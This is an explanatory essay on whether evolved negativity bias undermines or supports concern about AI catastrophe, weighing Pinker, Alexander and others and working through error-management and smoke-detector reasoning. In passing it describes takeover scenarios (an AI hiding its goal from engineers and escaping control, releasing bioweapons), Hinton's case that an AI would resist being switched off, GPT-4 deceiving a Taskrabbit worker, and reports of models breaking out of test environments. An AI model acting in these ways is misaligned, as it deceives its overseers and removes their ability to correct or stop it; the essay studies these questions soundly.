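# Does an Evolved Negativity Bias Explain Away Concern About AI Catastrophe, or Justify It?

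## What the dispute is about

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad events and bad news more attention and weight than equally strong good ones, and natural selection may have built it into people. It bears on whether it is rational to fear that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity, a dispute that intensified in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's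 post had over 150 million views two days after it went up (Forlini, 2026).

The quarrel that followed was partly about AI and partly about the people who fear it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". In October, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, went through Pinker's arguments and called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) replied at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Among other writers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers they need not worry about extinction (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*), while the historian Rutger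 Bregman told them to panic (Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*).

### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. The definition includes loss of control because people worried about AI rarely mean extinction alone. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the 1,580 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

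*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and Pinker quotes, gives a detailed account of how extinction could happen. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then releases biological weapons in mid-2030 because people have become an impediment. Lasting loss of control is harder to picture. People might be alive and even comfortable, but no government, company or electorate could overrule the AI systems or hope to regain that power.

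Most of the harm that people expect from AI falls outside the definition of catastrophe. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries about economic and social upheaval, and thinks that blind belief in the extinction warnings will make people miss it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Either harm could be terrible without being a catastrophe, though a large enough war fought with AI would be a borderline case. So a person can think AI is dangerous and still reject the fear in dispute, which is roughly Pinker's position.

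The estimates also cover different periods. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, and Hubinger's figure runs to about 2036. Alexander's odds, which Pinker reports as between one in five and one in three, have no date. Marcus's title denies extinction by 2030, and someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2030s could agree with both that title and Hubinger's number.

### Belief and precaution

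Concern about a danger has two parts: belief, which is how probable someone thinks the danger is, and precaution, which is what they would do to guard against it. People don't usually distinguish the two in conversation, so "Are you worried about AI?" could be a question about either.

Someone who trusts a forecast of a 20% chance of rain thinks the day will probably stay dry, and would bet that way at even odds. Carrying an umbrella can still be sensible. If carrying it counts as one unit of nuisance and a soaking counts as ten, then over ten such days a person who always carries the umbrella puts up with ten units. A person who never carries it gets soaked about twice, which comes to about twenty. If a soaking were only three times as bad as carrying the umbrella, going without it would come to about six units, and leaving it at home would be better even with the same forecast. The response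 threshold, which is the probability of rain above which the umbrella is worth carrying, depends on how bad a soaking is compared with carrying the umbrella, not on how likely rain is.

Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10% is also compatible with thinking that humanity will most likely survive, although he gave only a lower limit and his own figure may be much higher. The improbability of extinction is therefore an objection to precaution only if the probability is very small, or if the precautions are very expensive or don't work.

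In the autumn's commentary, each of the two parts appears without the other. Franzen doubts that the species is in nearly as much danger as the worst fears suggest, but sees "tremendous value" in political agreements and industry cooperation on AI safety. Forlini complains that Coxon announced a frightening belief but failed to tell anyone what to do about it.

Some critics dispute only the belief. The economist Tim Harford treats "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as a number that people make up because thinking through the details is hard (Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*). Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Even if they are right, it is not obvious what follows for precaution, because people without a weather forecast still have to decide whether to take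 an umbrella. Robbins's piece is a satire, but it fairly observes that Pinker and Alexander both think the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree much more about belief than about whether to take any precautions at all.

### False alarms, misses and biases

Negativity bias means giving a bad event more weight than an equally strong good one. Someone who thinks more about a broken leg than about a pleasant lunch isn't showing the bias, because the broken leg is the bigger event. A fairer test would compare losing fifty pounds with finding fifty pounds, or one criticism with one compliment of the same force. Extinction is about as large a bad event as there could be, so people who give it great weight are showing the bias only if they give it more weight than its size and probability warrant.

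Weighing bad news heavily makes some mistakes more common and others rarer. A danger either exists or doesn't, and people either respond or don't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **People respond** | Justified alarm: they pay for the response and avoid some or all of the harm | False alarm: they pay for the response and get nothing for it |
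| **People do not respond** | Miss: they save the cost of responding and suffer the harm | Justified calm: they pay nothing and suffer nothing |

A false alarm is a response to a danger that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to respond to one that does. People who become quicker to take alarm, without getting better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones, will have fewer misses and more false alarms. Both terms describe outcomes, not the quality of decisions, so carrying an umbrella on a day that turns out dry is a false alarm but may still have been the right decision.

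The table oversimplifies the choice about AI. Responses range from outside inspection of AI companies to a complete halt in development, and any of them might fail even if the danger is real. Nobody can yet tell whether it is real, and the outcome may not settle the question. An extinction that people failed to guard against would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. If people respond and nothing terrible happens, they may never learn whether they prevented a catastrophe or guarded against an imaginary one.

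A bias is a systematic lean over many cases, and it doesn't make the answer in any one case wrong. A football referee who gives the home side more than its share of penalties over a season is biased, but any particular penalty may be correct, and an unbiased referee will still make mistakes in both directions. Proof that people lean toward alarm would give them a reason to adjust their view of AI, but it would not show that they are wrong. Someone who discovered that fear had doubled Hubinger's figure ought to halve it, but would still face a large danger, with at least a 5% chance of extinction within a decade.

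Psychologists can detect a bias by checking many past judgments against what happened. An AI catastrophe is a single case with no result yet, so they cannot measure how biased people are on this question. They have to infer it from how people judge other things, such as money, faces or news stories, and then argue that the same bias applies to AI.

### Where a worry comes from

Someone who makes a debunking argument claims that a belief has lost its support because what caused it does not depend on whether it is true. If a woman is sure that her train leaves at noon, then realises she only dreamt it, she should stop relying on that belief, even though it may still be true.

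By the autumn of 2026, critics commonly made debunking arguments about AI, but they attributed the concern to quite different causes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats tales of AI seizing resources and manipulating people as evidence more about the people who tell them than about language models. Axios reports that other critics suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Alexander answers that experts with no company ties are just as concerned, and that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. His answer may refute the commercial explanation, but it is weaker against negativity bias, which honest and independent people would share with everyone else.

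Repetition is another possible explanation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's audience with those of earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 made a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. He adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Neither the size of the audience nor the cascade is therefore evidence about whether Coxon's claim is true.

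It also matters whose worry a debunker is trying to explain. Franzen cites a poll from the week of the resignation in which 64% of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. (The polling firm has Democratic ties, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions.) A cascade in September 2026 might well account for a jump in that number, but it can't account for what AI researchers told Grace and colleagues in 2024. Even a good explanation of the public's fear may therefore give no reason to discount the specialists' estimates.

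### The positions, and where they part

On negativity bias in particular, people have taken four positions:

- Fear of an AI catastrophe is a by-product of the bias, and people can discount it accordingly (Pinker, whose 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* blames much modern gloom on habits of mind of this kind, comes closest to this view).
- A lean toward alarm is sound policy, because missing a real catastrophe would cost far more than guarding against an imaginary one.
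- The stronger bias runs the other way, toward complacency about dangers that are abstract, remote or without precedent.
- The origin of the worry settles nothing, and only evidence about AI can show whether the worry is justified.

Joe Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, argues that people are complacent about AI risk. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026), he imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing all human life at some point in the next fifty years. He thinks most people would hold off. Yet AI researchers quote odds at least that bad for their own field, and development continues at full speed. The claim of complacency is a little hard to square with a worried public and the 150 million views of an alarming post, though people can read such a post without acting on it.

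Two arguments for concern rest on evidence about AI itself and don't depend on how anyone feels about bad news. Bregman appeals to the forecasting record of the alarmed experts, who he says have been right for a decade while the sceptics were wrong. Others would point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

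The four positions are less opposed than they look. A person could hold that negativity bias has inflated the probabilities people quote, and also that the precautions are worth taking at the corrected probability. Someone else could think the public too frightened and governments too relaxed. The real disagreements are narrower:

- How strong is negativity bias, and did natural selection produce it? A weak or patchy effect could not explain much of anyone's fear.
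- Does it distort what people believe, or only what they choose to do? If it works on choices alone, it gives no reason to revise an estimate like Hubinger's.
- Does it in fact produce worry about AI? People can have the bias and still worry about AI for other reasons, or not worry at all.
- When does showing a bias defeat a belief? The woman who dreamt her departure time should start again from nothing, but someone who has also read the timetable need not.
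- What would a false alarm about AI cost, and what would a miss cost? The case for leaning toward alarm is strong if precautions are cheap and effective, and much weaker if they mean giving up cures and prosperity that AI would otherwise have brought.

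## The case that bias explains the worry away

In a 2018 essay for *The Globe and Mail*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker gave the most careful version of the argument that bias explains fear of catastrophe. He asked what it means to put a probability on a disaster that has never happened.

### Pinker's doubts about doomsday numbers

Pinker argues that when an expert gives an unprecedented catastrophe a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001, the number is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year because many burned down in earlier years, but nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilisation ends. He doesn't think mathematics can make such estimates reliable. Researchers can plot past wars or cyberattacks by size and extend the curve to larger and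 rarer ones, but the few very large events on record tend to stray from the curve, so it is a poor guide to events of that size.

The argument so far gives no reason to think the estimates are too high, because a sceptic's tiny probability also reflects only how confident the sceptic is. To show that the errors lean toward alarm, Pinker makes three claims about psychology. First, people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it (availability bias), so a science-fiction plot can worry them as much as a real hazard. Second, negativity bias pushes their estimates up further. Third, commentators compete for gravitas, and those who spread fear look serious and responsible while calmer ones look complacent and naive.

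Negativity bias plays a small part in this argument. Pinker names it once and doesn't say how much it inflates anyone's estimate of the risk. Availability bias makes any vivid story seem more likely, so it should apply to a story of AI curing cancer as much as to one of AI killing everyone.

Pinker's cautionary tale is the Y2K bug. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many of their programs were still running as the year 2000 approached. People feared that at midnight on 1 January the programs would read the year as 1900 and crash, wiping out bank balances, shutting off hospital incubators, bringing down planes and launching nuclear missiles. Computer scientists, President Clinton and preachers gave warnings, and Jerry Falwell thought that God might be using the bug to humble America. The world spent a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming.

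Pinker, a former programmer, was sceptical of the warnings about the Y2K bug. He was in New Zealand, which he calls the first country to welcome the new millennium, and nothing happened at midnight, although one program on his laptop did give the date as "Jan. 1, 19100". The reprogrammers took the credit, but the absence of trouble did not prove that their work had prevented it. By Pinker's account, many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either.

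Pinker concludes only that people are "vulnerable to techno-apocalyptic delusions", not that every warning of catastrophe is a false alarm. But he puts annihilation by AI in the same class as Y2K. If Y2K was a false alarm, which is debatable, it shows that well-informed people can raise an expensive alarm over very little, but not how often they do. The example also has little to do with negativity bias, because Pinker had doubted the predictions based on what he knew about software.

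### Bad news, strangers and applause

Other writers have offered psychological explanations that sound like Pinker's, but these involve three different mechanisms: giving bad news too much weight, suspecting unknown agents, and gaining social rewards for warning of danger.

*How 'Negativity Bias' Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, focuses entirely on people's bias towards bad news. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just published a long attack on fears about AI, and AEI thought he had overlooked this bias, which it said "connects all the different facets of AI doomism". AEI suggests that our anxious, watchful ancestors on the African savannah survived more often than sleepy ones, so natural selection favoured anxiety. That anxiety may be less helpful in a world of security and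 abundance.

Watchfulness helped people survive on the savannah because the savannah was dangerous. But it misleads people today only if they face no comparable danger, and whether they do is in dispute. AEI's examples are also about jobs and communities that earlier economic changes destroyed, and it doesn't discuss extinction. AEI does accept that worry helps people plan, and it calls AI "a mixed bag of blessings and problems".

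Negativity bias could apply to any bad prospect, from AI to asteroids. The evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint proposed a cause that fits AI more closely in *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 essay for the magazine Quillette. Before courts and laws, strangers might rob or kill, so even an abandoned campsite or tracks in the dirt were reason to be wary. People feared strangers more if they seemed more powerful, so twenty sets of tracks were scarier than one, and a sophisticated weapon was scarier than a fishing pole. Clint suspects that powerful AI triggers the same fear because it is an unfamiliar mind of obvious ability.

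He cites aliens and ghosts as evidence that the alarm extends beyond human strangers. People imagine aliens crossing the galaxy to plunder the Earth, and ghosts who keep a dead person's memories but have become remorseless, although nothing about dying requires that. The examples are clever because, for ghosts at least, there is no real record of harm that could explain the fear. But they come largely from films, tabloids and ghost stories, and hostile aliens may be common in fiction because stories need a threat.

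Berent (2020), a psychologist at Northeastern University, reaches a similar view in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* by considering the legend of the golem, a man-made creature that comes to life. Berent thinks people mistake their own fear of such a creature for a threat from it, and so imagine it rebelling.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, focuses more on what people gain by raising the alarm. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter *The Batch*, he lists the commercial motives that other critics suspect, and adds that legislators can present themselves as saviours. He also describes a subtler process, which he says he has seen and which doesn't require anyone to lie. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention and praise, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, the wish to stay consistent with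 earlier statements keeps the person making such claims.

In an April 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, Amanda Gefter argues that people are frightened by a machine that wants something, no matter how much it knows. She argues that AI companies feed this fear in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's training and failures, because a frightening product sounds powerful.

Gefter's main example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his telling, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), so it hired a human through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. She checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. This is good fact-checking,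 and it would weaken Harari's story even if people had no bias. Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems developing a will to live. But she wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer that their models had broken out of test environments, so her evidence is incomplete.

The three mechanisms would affect different people and different fears. If people simply overweight bad news, they should also overrate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, so the bias can't explain why AI in particular alarms them. Suspicion of unknown agents would inflate fear of AI systems that act on their own, but it shouldn't much affect fear of people who misuse them. It might also fade as the systems become familiar. Social reward acts most directly on what people say in public, so it should be weakest where a warning wins no audience. It plausibly explains the warnings of some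 famous alarmists, but not the worry that researchers reported in the survey by Grace and colleagues, because answering a questionnaire rarely brings fame.

### From bias to policy, step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole route from a bias to a policy. Assembled from their texts, it goes roughly like this:

1. People give threats more weight than the evidence warrants.
2. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe against past cases, so such estimates depend heavily on personal judgment.
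3. The tendency to overweight threats has therefore inflated the estimates.
4. Without the inflation, there would be little reason to expect a catastrophe.
5. People should therefore discount the worry and treat the probability as very small.
6. A probability that small doesn't justify the precautions that worried people propose.
7. Governments and companies should therefore drop those precautions.

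Pinker and AEI both argue for step 1. Clint makes a narrower claim, that people overweight threats from unfamiliar minds. Ng argues instead that the people who give the warnings have reasons to exaggerate. Pinker also argues for step 2, and Tim Harford's complaint that people make up their P(doom) supports it. Clint came close to step 2 when he wrote that he knew of nobody qualified to predict the future of AI.

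Pinker and AEI assert step 3 without measurements to support it. Researchers could test it directly by checking whether people with a strong negativity bias give higher odds of an AI catastrophe than people with a weak one, but neither Pinker nor AEI cites such a test.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which psychology can't establish. Knowing that an estimate is inflated doesn't tell us how large it would have been without the bias. Hubinger's figure would be far from negligible even if it were halved. Pinker wrote in 2018 that biases "inflate" the estimates, which allows for some real risk. The editor's introduction to Pinker's essay in *Possible Minds* makes the stronger claim that prophecies of doom "spring from the worst of our psychological biases". On that view, there may be no reason for worry left once the bias is removed, but the view assumes step 4.

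James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, openly assumes that people who warn of AI catastrophe are wrong. His *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists predictions of disaster that failed, among them mass famine and peak oil, and then says of those who warn about AI, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". To explain their warnings, he suggests the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and the larger audience that scary stories attract. These may be good explanations of why people would be mistaken about AI, but they aren't evidence that people are mistaken, because Lewis assumed that from the start. His list also favors his case a little by including a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Covid-19 killed fewer people, seven million by his count, but the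 danger was real.

Some people who offer a psychological explanation stop before step 5. Berent writes that her account doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible, though she calls such scenarios improbable and wants people to rein in their fear. Ng says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather debate policies on their merits.

Step 6 is the step people most often leave unstated, although it depends on the response threshold as well as the probability. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he gives reasons for thinking alarm harmful but no threshold above which people should worry about an existential threat. Pinker does supply part of what is missing by arguing that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic.

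Lewis reaches step 7. He calls the dozens of norms for responsible AI "unnecessary when not fatuous", and thinks turning them into law would stifle economies. AEI goes only part of the way. It opposes trying to stop a transition it considers inevitable, but wants to soften the harm. Pinker stops well short of step 7. In 2018 he asked for threats to be ranked and reduced, and called this the opposite of complacency. Robbins reports that Pinker's 2026 proposals for AI include making companies liable for the harm they cause. Someone who accepts everything Pinker has written about bias could therefore support a good deal of regulation.

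### What Pinker says about AI itself

Pinker has never relied on bias alone. "Of course, people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real," he wrote in 2018, and he then gave two reasons to think this risk isn't real, both of which are arguments for step 4.

One argument is that people who expect AI to seize power confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans because evolution produced both, but engineers can build an intelligent system that has no desire to rule anyone. Clint makes the same point by noting that a panda is far cleverer than a wasp but much less aggressive, and that people bred dogs to be both smart and tame.

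Pinker also argues against the fear that AI would wreck the world while single-mindedly pursuing a goal people had given it. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. Pinker replies that people would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He adds that the machine would have to be clever enough to rewire brains, yet misunderstand a simple instruction.

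These arguments are serious but contested. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told Gefter that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. If so, an AI could resist being switched off without wanting power for its own sake. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. One reply to Pinker's argument about a dim-witted genius is that an AI might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. A theory of human fear can't settle how AI systems acquire their aims, which is a question for computer science.

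Pinker took a sharper tone in remarks that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He called discussions of the AI threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI". He said the participants had a bad habit of starting from a couple of assumptions and piling one dubious step on another.

Criticism of this kind is partly about arguments and partly about the people who make them, and in September 2026 Alexander and Pinker quarrelled over this distinction. Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He also accused Pinker of promoting the idea that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In his open letter, Pinker denied having called Alexander names and apologised for any accidental offence. He insisted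 that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person", and said his main contribution had been a set of arguments about AI.

Pinker's distinction is sound but limited. Saying that negativity bias has inflated someone's fear is hardly an insult, since nearly everyone, including Pinker, is thought to have the bias. But this explanation shifts attention from the danger to the person worried about it, which can reasonably annoy someone who has spent years on the arguments.

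The first of the four arguments Pinker listed in the open letter is that worried people treat intelligence as a single quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, to clever humans and then to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

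Alexander replied in October that he needs no special theory of intelligence. In the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the series will eventually overtake people. He added that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have found this across animal species, and in AI the models that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

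Alexander then went through Pinker's record, which by his account shows Pinker already doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 the two joined a long exchange about whether larger models would be more capable. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected later models to overcome such failures, but Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker observed that the models of that time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

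GPT-4 could add two and one, and Alexander notes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. He concedes that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

Pinker has been wrong about AI's progress often enough, and always by underestimating it, that his doubts about how far AI will advance deserve little weight. Clint's 2017 essay has held up even less well. He wrote that the kind of AI that resembles the nervous system "can do almost nothing", and neural networks are now the basis of every leading system. But these errors are about what AI can do, and they are much weaker evidence against claims about what an AI would try to do. A person could misjudge every model since GPT-2 and still be right that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate.

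In November Pinker turned the question of track records around. *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, had named 2027 as the most likely year, then about six weeks away. The jibe is only half fair, because the median forecasts behind the scenario were somewhat later and the scenario itself puts the killing in 2030.

The same essay contains Pinker's most detailed argument that extinction is improbable, according to NetEase's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of it. Six things would have to happen: someone builds a superhuman AI; the AI forms the goal of killing everyone; it hides that goal from its engineers and escapes their control; it has the physical means to kill more than eight billion people; it overcomes resistance at every stage; and it carries out the whole plan without a fatal mistake. Because the six probabilities multiply, each would need to be about 82% for the overall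 probability to reach 30%.

The arithmetic is correct and a useful check for anyone persuaded by the story's vividness. But each of the six probabilities has to assume that the earlier events have happened. An AI able to deceive the engineers who built and tested it would have a better chance than most of overcoming armies and governments, so 82% may not be outlandish for the later links. The AI could also kill people without intending to, as in a scenario Pinker mentions in which waste heat from its factories boils the oceans. And because the chain ends in extinction, it leaves out a lasting loss of human control, which would not require the AI to kill eight billion people.

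Robbins reports that Pinker is also reassured because AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander answers that people will hand over that power themselves.

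## The case that leaning toward alarm is the right policy

Someone could accept that people react to threats more strongly than the evidence warrants, and still think they are right to do so. Burnt toast can set off a kitchen smoke alarm when there is no fire, but few people would swap the alarm for one that sounds only when a fire is certain. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies why natural selection left people open to disease, calls this the smoke detector principle. A well-designed defence gives many false alarms when each one does little harm and a missed threat would be ruinous.

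### Why a good alarm is often wrong

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the idea to the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough. Doctors can often block these with drugs without doing harm, which makes the defences look excessive and raises the puzzle of why natural selection would have produced so much useless suffering.

His answer starts with an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. If it runs from a harmless noise, it wastes some energy, but if it keeps grazing and there is a lion, it may die. As long as lions and harmless animals sometimes make the same noise, no impala can avoid both errors. Because missing a lion is so much worse than running needlessly, jumpier impalas leave more descendants, up to the point where the extra running does more harm than the attacks it prevents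 would have done.

Selection doesn't maximise fear. In *Fear and Fitness*, Marks and Nesse (1994) give the example of a grazing deer that lifts its head every few seconds to look for predators. It is safer than a deer that seldom looks up, but it has less time to eat, mate and care for its young. On islands without predators, many species lost the tendency to flee, and they died out quickly when people arrived with predators.

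Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended this reasoning from bodily defences to human judgment. They argue that if one of two errors was consistently more harmful over the course of evolution, selection will have favoured minds that lean toward the less harmful one, even if those minds make more mistakes in total. Engineers likewise design fire alarms to risk false alarms rather than miss a fire. Scientists, however, usually regard a false discovery as worse than a missed one, so they demand strong evidence before they announce a discovery.

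Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. They reasoned that for ancestral women, trusting a man who then left was a worse mistake than doubting one who would have stayed, and predicted that women today would be sceptical of men's commitment. They asked 217 undergraduates to rate, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with statements such as the claim that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. Women averaged 4.52 and men 3.96. The result fits the prediction, but the women may have been right about men, since the study had no independent measure of how committed men are. The theory also doesn't always predict pessimism. It predicts a bias toward the less harmful error, so where trying and failing does little harm, it predicts optimism.

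### Deriving the response threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is present, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. Both losses measure, in the same units, how much worse off the mistake leaves someone than the right choice would have.

Responding is a mistake only if the danger is absent, which has probability 1 − *p*. Its expected cost, meaning the average over many such occasions, is therefore (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not responding is a mistake only if the danger is present, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Responding is the cheaper policy when

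(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The fraction on the right is the response threshold. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, and people should respond only when the danger is more likely than not. The threshold falls as misses become more harmful.

The earlier umbrella example fits the formula. *F* is 1, and *M* is 9, the ten units lost in a soaking minus the one lost by carrying the umbrella, so the threshold is 10%. With the milder soaking, *M* is 2 and the threshold rises to a third, which is above the 20% chance of rain.

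Nesse's version of the rule looks different but comes to the same thing. He compares the full cost of responding with the full cost of an unprotected attack, and says that an animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion is greater than the first divided by the second. If fleeing costs 100 calories and an attack costs 10,000, the threshold is 1%. (In the symbols above, *F* is 100 and *M* is 9,900, because an animal that flees a real lion also spends the 100.)

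Suppose that a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/101, or just under 1%. Of 101 noises at the threshold, a hundred are harmless and one is a lion. Fleeing from all of them wastes 100*F*, and ignoring all of them leads to one miss, which is also a loss of 100*F*. The two losses are equal, which is why this is the threshold. If each noise has a 2% chance of being a lion, fleeing is clearly better. Over a hundred such noises, fleeing loses 98*F* and staying put loses 200*F*, even though 98 of the hundred flights are from harmless noises.

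Suppose that over a season an impala hears 1,000 faint noises, one of them made by a lion; 100 moderate noises, five of them made by lions; and ten loud noises, eight of them made by lions. The harm from a miss is again 100*F*.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1,400*F* |
| Flee if a lion is more likely than not (loud noises) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 602*F* |
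| Flee if the chance of a lion is above 1% (moderate and loud noises) | 97 | 1 | 98 | 197*F* |
| Flee from every noise | 1,096 | 0 | 1,096 | 1,096*F* |

An impala that flees only when a lion is probable makes the fewest mistakes, but those mistakes do three times as much harm in total as the mistakes of an impala that flees whenever the chance of a lion is at least 1%. An impala that flees from everything never fails to flee a lion, but it does worse overall than either of the others.

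Nesse's figure of 99% false alarms in his 1% example applies to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more often lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. In the table, it is 97 out of 110, or 88%.

Bruce Schneier, in *Fear and Overreaction*, quotes Nesse's conclusion that the overresponsiveness of many defences "is an illusion". An observer who only counts mistakes will think the third impala is too nervous. The fourth impala, which really is too nervous, would look the same, and the observer can tell them apart only by weighing how much harm their mistakes do.

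### How strong the evidence has to be

In practice, an animal has to estimate the probability of danger from a cue and some sense of how common the danger is. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise, treats these two separately.

Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of the cue, which is how much more probable the cue is if the danger is real than if it is not. Let *O* be the prior odds against danger, which is the probability that there is no danger divided by the probability that there is, before the cue arrives. After the cue, the odds in favour of danger are *L* / *O*. The threshold derived above, put as odds, is *F* / *M*. So the best policy is to respond when

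*L* > *O* × (*F* / *M*).

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use the example of a long thin shape in the grass. Suppose there are nine sticks for every snake, so *O* is 9, and failing to notice a snake does fifty times as much harm as jumping away from a stick. Then jumping is the better choice whenever *L* exceeds 9/50, or 0.18. A walker should jump even at a shape five times as typical of sticks as of snakes, which has about a 2% chance of being a snake.

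If a bite were no worse than a needless jump, *L* would have to exceed 9, and the walker should wait for strong evidence before treating anything as a snake. The evidence needed rises with the rarity of a danger and falls with the harm it would do. An AI catastrophe is arguably both rare and harmful, since nothing like it has happened before and it could hardly be worse. People who stress that it is unprecedented will ask for proof, while those who stress how bad it would be will act on hints. The formula can't settle their disagreement without estimates of the probabilities and harms involved.

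### What better information does

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse calculated how often a well-set defence would be wrong. He supposed that fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and that an attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile when the chance of attack exceeds one in a thousand, and at that threshold 999 of every 1,000 flights are false alarms. He later wrote in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

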